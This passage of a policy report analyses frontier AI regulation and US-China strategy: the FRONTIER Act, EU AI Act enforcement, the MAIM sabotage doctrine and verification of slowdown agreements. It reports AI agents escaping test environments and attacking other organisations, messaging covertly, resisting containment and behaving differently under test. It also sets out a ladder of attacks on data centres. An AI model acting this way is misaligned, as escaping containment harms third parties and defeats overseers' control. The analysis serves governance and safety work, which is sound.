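The Senate has been slower to agree on a text. In September opponents blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to frontier models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks that month between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They also discussed letting the government block a release, but disagreed about who should run the tests.

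The simplest proposal, made in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models before anyone could sell them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The senators were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

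### The Commission's powers and its questions to two companies

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

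The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the model withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €30 billion is €900 million. As in the FRONTIER Act, developers do not need official approval before each release.

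By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

*The Next Web* reported in October that some lawyers think the companies' tests fall outside the AI Act, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This argument fits the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, which their developers were already supplying to customers, although the Commission might still have to show that these models were on the European market.

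The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The agents did affect the real world, but the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI believed its exercise was sealed. A court could therefore find that a developer must follow the law if it tests outside the laboratory on purpose but not if it does so by mistake, though that would be an odd result.

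The companies might also have a defence based on timing. The July attacks happened after the duties took effect but before the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI's containment failure in September might be easier to investigate because it came later, but it too involved a research model.

### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

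The report relies on what insiders told journalists, so it is better evidence of what people at the companies think than of what the models can do. But it shows why a law that applies only at release could backfire. A company could avoid the test by not selling the model, while still using it to write code and design its successor.

As written, the FRONTIER Act handles this case fairly well. The verifier's work covers internal use, and an emergency order can stop that use. Every three months, developers in the upper two tiers must normally send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident wherever it happens.

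The July break-in shows why that last rule might be hard to apply. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents that were exchanging messages through an internal system. If this was a loss of control, the company would have had to report it by 30 June. By 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, the maximum penalty would have reached $20 million. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have said that an unexpected message board was a software fault. The 72-hour reporting period also starts only when a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company that monitors less would have less to report. The verifier's duty to assess monitoring would have to make up for that.

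Other proposals deal with parts of the problem. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how AI systems develop later models (Office of Rep. Whitesides). Officials would learn more about internal use but gain no power to stop it.

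The AI Act's reach over models kept for internal use is less clear. Its preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and the strongest internal models would almost certainly qualify. The Commission could therefore argue that the law still covers such a model when it is kept internal. A company could reply that a preamble only guides interpretation, and that the act's binding articles place these duties on developers that put a model on the European market.

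### A foreign model that anyone can download

No American or European verifier works inside the companies that make Chinese open-weight models, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The FRONTIER Act applies to any developer operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Beijing company with American users. But a Chinese start-up may never spend the $10 billion that triggers independent verification, even if its model is nearly as capable as the best American ones.

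The compute threshold could also miss some models. At peak 8-bit speed, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have taken more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and real training is slower. A site as large as the one at Horinger could do it in about a week, so the biggest Chinese developers can probably cross the threshold if they want to. Distillation lets other developers stay below it. As methods improve, dangerous models will need less compute, but the bill lets officials only raise the threshold, so Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

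An emergency order would have limited effect even on a covered model. It restricts the developer, but copies may already be running on the servers of American cloud companies that did not train the model. Regulators could reach those companies with a separate rule for large hosts, which would make casual misuse harder but would not stop a group with its own hardware.

The AI Act has a lower threshold, and its exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk. The €15 million alternative also prevents a small developer from escaping with a trivial fine. But the Commission may struggle to collect from a company with no European assets, and withdrawing a model from the European market does not remove copies that criminals have saved. Governments still have to test downloaded copies of these models quickly, as CAISI already does, and prepare hospitals and utilities for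 what they find.

### Whether tests would cost a country its lead

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say safety rules are compatible with American leadership in AI. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that America could lead the world in AI while "being clear-eyed about the risks". Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred one national standard to a "fifty-state patchwork", in effect arguing that a federal law could save companies time.

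How much delay a test causes depends on the stage at which it takes place. A 45-day wait before each public release would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. The developer can train its next model during the wait, so the delay need not add up from one release to the next. A rule that covers all American developers also prevents any one of them from gaining an advantage by skipping the test.

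Tests before internal use delay the developer more, because the waits add up if each model helps to build the next. After four generations, the developer would be 180 days behind where it would otherwise have been, which would use up most of the lead. The objection is therefore strongest against the checks that would have mattered most in July. A sensible compromise would be to allow limited internal use under close monitoring during the test, and require a full stop only if something goes wrong.

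Emergency orders could delay a company far more than routine testing would. A 45-day order followed by a 90-day one would keep a model out of use for about four and a half months. But the secretary would have to justify each order, and a model that really threatens mass casualties would give little advantage in a race.

Periodic audits cause hardly any delay, and they are also the rules most likely to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Rules that avoid delay may therefore change little at the companies that already had the best practices.

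### Whether tests are reliable enough for a law

A stronger objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure what these laws would require developers to measure. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) raises this objection to OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, noting that the evaluation methods do not yet exist and that CAISI has limited capacity. Measurement is even harder when models detect signs of a test, because they may then behave differently.

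This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a failure is still useful evidence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 40 of these while wrongly flagging 45 of the 900 safe ones. A model that fails then has a 47% chance of being dangerous, up from 10% before the test, while a model that passes still has an almost 7% chance. A regulator could reasonably investigate every failure and restrict the model during the investigation, but it could not reasonably give a developer legal protection for passing.

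The FRONTIER Act only partly accounts for this. To license a verifier, officials must find its plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses meet the standard. No honest applicant could promise that with present methods, so officials would have to refuse everyone or accept a weaker assurance. A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it assessed falls short of the standard, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections. This penalty usefully discourages lax work, but it also encourages verifiers to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

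There may also be too few verifiers. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must provide independent checks at first, because no private market for them exists yet, and can gradually hand over the work if one develops. This is more realistic than waiting for licensed companies to appear, but CAISI would need many more staff, and its testers would need protection from the White House officials some of them have been asked to report to.

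Some of the most useful duties do not depend on good tests. After an accident, investigators can establish whether a developer was monitoring its training runs, kept records that agents could not alter, and reported an alert on time. OpenAI would have failed the monitoring duty in July, regardless of its models' scores on ExploitGym.

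## Three strategies towards a rival state: winning, threatening sabotage and agreeing to slow down

Laws such as the EU's AI Act bind companies that want to sell in a particular market, but they give a government no control over what a rival state builds for itself. American officials and researchers have proposed three responses. The United States could try to win the race, threaten to sabotage projects that look too dangerous, or agree with China to slow down. How well each would work depends on how China reacts and how much the two countries can find out about each other's AI.

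### The case for winning

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan aimed to speed up American AI by removing regulations, to build data centres, power supplies and chip factories faster, and to sell American AI to allies while keeping the best chips from rivals. It stated that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites this line as an example of a more widely held view.

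Much of the plan concerns markets and technical standards, where a country could come second and still prosper. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had a more decisive contest in mind in 2024 when it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The usual argument for such urgency is that AGI could bring a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate every other state. If that is true, and if China will try to build AGI whatever the United States does, then holding back would leave Americans at China's mercy.

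Another argument for speed does not depend on who wins. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on how dangerous a fast race would be. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the worst time is the long period before AGI arrives, when each state knows that something important is coming but cannot tell how far its rival has got. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. When one state acts to protect itself, another that cannot judge its purpose feels threatened and arms itself too. The United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while still unsure of each other's strength and intentions.

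A faster race would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI to help governments avoid mistakes, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to its economy. If both sides used such simulations and got similar results, they would be less likely to start a war that neither wanted.

Kreps's argument assumes that governments can see benchmark results, the size of training runs and other signs of progress, but a state that is trying to win has reasons to hide them. Kreps acknowledges that a state which discloses more than its rival may be at a disadvantage. The argument also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, a former adviser at OpenAI, predicts in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since the collection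 was published has been closer to Brundage's forecast. If the uncertain period will be short anyway, a state gains little by speeding up and has less time to prepare for a crisis.

### What a race could cost

Brundage describes two kinds of war that a race would make more likely. In a "flash war", two militaries' automated systems react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before any official can step in, much as automated trading contributed to the 2010 stock market "flash crash". In a pre-emptive war, a state attacks a rival because it believes the rival's AI will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear weapons. AI could change the military balance within weeks, whereas Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines, treaties and shared ideas about deterrence.

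Experts disagree about whether AI could neutralise a nuclear arsenal. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. Submarines, the part of a nuclear arsenal that is hardest to find, could then become detectable while the United States was still putting its newest ones into service. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that even AGI could make a first strike reliable, because the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep some systems off any network, while the attacker cannot rehearse the operation.

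Fearon argues persuasively that a sensible leader would not risk a first strike, since a failed one would mean nuclear retaliation. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its submarines are about to become detectable might still strike first. A race could therefore cause a war even if the winner would never have gained the advantage its rival feared.

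### A decision matrix for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice as a matrix. They begin with the values they think supporters of racing have in mind, then revise two of them. These are the values to one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race (supporters' view) | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back (supporters' view) | 3 | 0 |
| Race (revised) | 3 | 1 |
| Hold back (revised) | 3 | 0 |

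On the supporters' view, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both countries would prefer that neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it makes several catastrophes more likely. These include loss of control, deliberate misuse, preventive war and a series of disruptions that society cannot absorb. Better alignment would do little to prevent the last three, and the laws and institutions that could help take time to build. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because discovering that a model is dangerous achieves little if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping.

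They reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Its rival could distil or steal the leading model, or sabotage the project. A sudden acceleration, in which AI improves itself, would make a long lead more likely, but would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own system.

The paper's conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant strategy is true only in the strict sense. In the revised matrix, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. The case for restraint therefore depends on a further claim, that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race too.

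Let q be the chance that the rival races if one's own country does, and p the chance that it races if one's own country holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2q and holding back is worth 3 − 3p, so restraint is better when

p < 2q/3

If an American race would make a Chinese one 90% likely, restraint would be the better choice only if it brought that chance below 60%. The paper uses its numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the 60% is not an estimate, but it does show how much influence over the rival the argument for restraint requires. The paper also mentions the risk of human extinction, which could change the matrix more radically. If a race might end in extinction, a mutual race could be worse than domination by the rival. Its value would then be below zero, and a country should hold back even if it were certain that its rival would race.

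*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H20 chips supports this finding, although Chinese leaders may simply be preparing to use their own chips in a longer contest. Even so, it seems that American restraint could have some effect on what China does.

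### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states would not let anybody win. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

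First, each state spies on the other's AI companies to detect any project that could bring dominance. The clearest sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. In one scenario, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take one year.

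Hendrycks and colleagues think the state could not tolerate its rival's project. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. They also expect leaders in a race to accept a more than 10% chance of losing control. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of about three in a million on the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

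The state therefore attacks before the project is finished. The authors arrange its options as a ladder:

- spying on staff communications, devices and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

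If each state expects the other to sabotage a bid for dominance, neither has much reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this threat already exists and that governments only need to recognise it, without long treaty negotiations.

The threat of sabotage works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Putting them underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could still use hackers or insiders, or attack before the site was finished. The paper recommends that states agree not to try such protection, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities and telling rivals in advance which actions would bring which response.

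Hendrycks and colleagues reject both trying to win and agreeing to slow down. They argue that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be easy to see from space and would invite an attack. They also argue that a voluntary halt would fail because nobody could verify it and because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the halt.

### What a saboteur could see

Hendrycks and colleagues say that one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. They are probably right that spies could get in, since RAND's researchers have found that frontier companies are years away from keeping out the most capable state hackers. But a spy who reads employees' messages learns only what the employees know. OpenAI's staff took days to link the Hugging Face attack to their own agents, and a foreign agency reading their messages would have been no quicker. Agents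 would also do most of the work in an intelligence recursion, so a spy might have to read the agents' messages too.

Covert sabotage can also delay a project without deterring the next one. According to the paper, training runs often go wrong for unclear reasons, so an attack can pass as a fault, which limits the diplomatic damage. But if a company thinks a software bug ruined its training run, it will fix the bug and start again.

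Sabotage that only delays a rival may sometimes be enough. An attack that set the leading American developer back by seven months would erase its lead over China. The United States has more to lose from an exchange of such attacks, although it also has more data centres to fall back on.

### Where the red line would be

AI research is being automated gradually, which makes it hard for a state to say when a rival's project has become intolerable. Acting at the first sign of automation would mean attacking ordinary commercial work, but a state that waits until the project has no human researchers left may be too late to stop it. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have openly said that they expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, yet there is no public sign that China has threatened to stop them.

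Supporters of the sabotage strategy argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, which would let rivals tell whether a project is a bid for dominance or a consumer service. They suggest using AI systems to examine code on site and report only whether the project is within its declared limits. This would help, but an agreement to slow down would need much the same verification. If inspectors could do this work reliably, the objection that nobody can verify a halt would be much weaker.

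### Dispersed compute

Large AI sites, such as SpaceXAI's in Memphis, are now tempting targets for sabotage. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one site, and that developers are learning to spread training over several. They expect sabotage to slow AI development but doubt that it could stop development for good. Automated research may be even easier to spread out than training, because thousands of AI agents can work in different buildings and exchange results.

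Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff may postpone superintelligence, which would leave more time for safety research and diplomacy, but they do not promise a permanent halt. However, dispersing data centres would also make every attack larger, because the attacker would need to hit more sites. Attacks on many of those sites would disrupt other customers, as happened to the banks and delivery companies that used Amazon's Gulf data centres. Building in remote areas protects the neighbours, but not a hospital that keeps its records on the same servers.

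### Escalation

A threat of sabotage is believable only if carrying it out would be better for the state making it than doing nothing. Suppose Chinese leaders think an American project has a 10% chance of causing China a loss of 100, for an expected loss of 10. Covert sabotage would bring an expected loss of 2, counting the risk of discovery. A missile strike would bring a 30% chance of a war that also causes a loss of 100, for an expected loss of 30. If each was sure to stop the project, the leaders would use sabotage but not missiles.

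If the company learned to keep hackers out, China's threat would be believable only against projects that China considered more than 30% likely to cause the loss. The better a company protects its computers, the further it can go before a rival would dare to stop it. This is awkward for the paper, which also favors strong security to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from stealing models. Measures that stop a well-funded criminal group may also frustrate a foreign intelligence service.

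Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that if cyberattacks stop working, only physical attacks will remain, and a government might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes a dangerous training run is taking place inside. The July incidents suggest another way a crisis could start. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could easily mistake this for the covert sabotage it would expect under MAIM.

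Deterrence also requires both sides to share some beliefs about AI. A government that regards AI as ordinary software will not expect anyone to risk war over a data centre. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and found nobody who was confident of predicting AI's effects. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Sabotage could probably delay a rival's project, but on this evidence a government should not count on the threat of sabotage alone to prevent one.

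### The employees' letter on pacing

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever.

The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for later coordination and were not asking anyone to change speed immediately. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract people who would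 disagree about when to slow down.

Some company leaders were also becoming more open to a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

### What pacing would limit

A report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assesses the letter's argument as three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having an option to slow down is a good response.

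The report finds evidence for the claim about automation. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks had shown no recent acceleration in AI progress. Full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

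IFP considers the claim about danger plausible but hard to measure. It worries most that large jumps in capability, like the one in hacking that came with Claude Mythos, could start to happen every week or even every day. Defenders would have less time to repair their systems, and a company's monitoring could fall behind its models.

Under IFP's version of pacing, experts would first decide which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, developing new applications, improving the safety of its models or helping society defend itself. Progress could still be much faster than today. IFP does not think the evidence justifies such limits yet, but it wants CAISI to prepare guidelines in case limits become necessary.

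This is more practical than a ban on training, because a company could keep earning money from its existing models. Gan's model also suggests that a shared limit on capability research could slow a race considerably. But it would be hard to define which research the limit covers. For example, a technique that makes agents follow instructions more reliably counts as safety research but also makes them better at AI research.

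### How inspectors could check

Under an agreement between states, each side would first declare its large data centres. IFP describes several technologies that could then show how the chips in them were being used. Meters could record a site's power consumption, which could be used to infer what type of work it was doing. Chips could contain secure components that confirm facts about their use. A trusted AI system could read sensitive files, report only whether the site had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

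Inspectors could also repeat a small sample of a site's computations to check the operator's reports. If an operator misreported 1% of its jobs, repeating 300 jobs chosen at random would expose at least one false report about 95% of the time.

None of these verification methods is ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying AI agreements. IFP recommends giving researchers access to small clusters of advanced chips and building a complete data centre that inspectors can verify. It also proposes a competition in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team has cheated. That seems a good way to find weaknesses before a government relies on the technology.

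Automated AI research may be especially hard to recognise. A power meter might distinguish training a model from running one, but an agent designing a new training method uses the same chips in much the same way as an agent writing accounting software. Repeating a computation shows that the reported program ran, but not what it was for. Limits on automated research would therefore probably require an inspector that could read the work itself, and companies and militaries would resist that most.

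### What would make cheating pay

A state could also avoid inspection by not declaring a site. A data centre as big as the one at Horinger in China would need roughly 100 megawatts of power, and satellites and infrared sensors have a reasonable chance of finding it. Counting chips is a weaker check, because Epoch's low and high estimates of the number smuggled into China differ by enough to fill about 16 sites of that size.

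Whether a state can expect to gain by cheating on an agreement to slow down depends on the reward, the penalty and the time it needs. Suppose a secret lead is worth 100 to the state, and discovery would deny it that lead and bring sanctions that do harm of 50. The state can then expect to gain if the chance of discovery is below two thirds. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the project each month, a four-month project has a 59% chance of being discovered, so cheating is worthwhile. A five-month project has a 67.2% chance, which is just high enough to make cheating a losing bet. As automated research becomes faster, cheating takes less time, so inspectors would have to keep improving to deter it.

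By complying, the United States would also in effect exchange its lead for China's promise to stop at the same capability threshold. The threshold would apply first to whichever country reached it first, so American companies would have to hold back while Chinese companies went on catching up. China might object if the agreement also limited compute, because this could make its shortage of chips permanent.

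IFP wants the United States to extend its lead with stronger chip controls, so that it has more time and a better bargaining position. Chinese negotiators may well ask for access to chips in return for inspections, and Washington would then have to decide whether it values the controls more than the agreement.

### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

AI companies could try to slow down without waiting for governments, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among competitors to delay better products looks much like an agreement to restrict output, and a good motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

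On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will probably need more than similar public statements, because courts generally require evidence of an agreement. The law also protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, and the July letter was such a request. A private promise by four chief executives to delay their next models would be much harder to defend.

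A company can lawfully hold back on its own, as Anthropic did when it paused general releases in November, and its rivals can lawfully respond by slowing down too. The law is less clear when a chief executive says in public that the company would pause if all its competitors did. That statement might appear to invite collusion, and American regulators sometimes treat such an invitation as unlawful in itself.

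The same Associated Press report says that Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Sharing test methods or incident reports does little to restrict competition, so Altman's position makes sense there, but Amodei's is stronger for any agreement on the timing of models. In November the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

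Guidance would reassure companies that want to discuss safety, but it could not stop private plaintiffs from suing over an agreement to slow down. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law, not making an agreement with each other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND collection, suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. Governments would have to be involved, because companies that formed a cartel on their own could be sued under antitrust law.

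### American talks with China

The United States and China have started to talk about AI again, though not yet about limiting it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

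Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced that the two governments would discuss AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. In November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

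A channel for rival states to report AI accidents to each other could become the equivalent of the nuclear notification convention that followed Chernobyl. It would require little of either side, because a government can report an accident without revealing how its best models work or accepting limits on them. Its value will depend on whether companies and officials pass on bad news quickly.

Former American officials told Chow that the talks could also give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China can learn about the United States too, so both sides may end up with fewer false beliefs about each other. IFP wants the two governments to also use the dialogue to draft guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare methods of verification. Neither government appears to have announced any limit on AI development.

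The connection with trade gives the talks a regular place on the agenda and the attention of powerful officials, but a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt them. An incident channel should keep working during such a quarrel, because the two governments would need it most in a crisis.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

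Britain will pursue the agreement when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no testers of their own.

The four aims do not include a limit on the speed of AI development. That should make the compact easier to accept, and incident reports and independent checks would be useful groundwork if countries later wanted to set such a limit. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, so either could weaken the text.

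Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Waiting avoids rules that conflict with those of other countries. It also means Britain will be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it does not yet require at home.

### What each strategy assumes

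The three strategies make different assumptions about the rival and need different information:

| Strategy | Assumption about the rival | What a government must be able to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | It will race whatever others do, and will not attack when it falls behind | Which country is ahead, and by how much |
| Threatening sabotage | It will hold back out of fear, and will not respond to sabotage with war | When a project becomes dangerous, and where its compute is |
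| Agreeing to slow down | It would hold back if it knew that others were doing so | How both sides use their compute, including undeclared sites |

Of the three strategies, racing requires the least information to begin, which is part of its appeal to a government that distrusts its rival. Later, however, a country needs to know how large its lead is to tell when it can safely slow down. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and that existing measurements are often wrong. Both countries could believe they were slightly behind, and each would then have a reason to cut its testing short.

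Mistakes are most dangerous under a strategy of sabotage, because a government that wrongly concludes its rival is close to superintelligence may attack a harmless data centre. Under an agreement, the same mistake would more likely lead it to demand an inspection. An agreement is more vulnerable to the opposite mistake, since a state that overlooks a rival's secret project could fall behind while keeping its own promises.

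The strategies can also conflict. To verify an agreement to slow down, each country would have to declare where its large data centres are, but a saboteur could use the same list to choose targets. A government that fears sabotage may therefore refuse to declare its sites or try to scatter them. A promise not to attack declared sites would make inspections easier to accept, although it would remove one way of punishing a country that cheats.

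Better verification would help under all three strategies. The leading state could judge whether it had time for more safety work, a potential saboteur could see that a data centre was doing ordinary business, and an agreement would be harder to evade. Governments can fund verification research now, before choosing a strategy, and they can set up the incident channel without waiting for the results.
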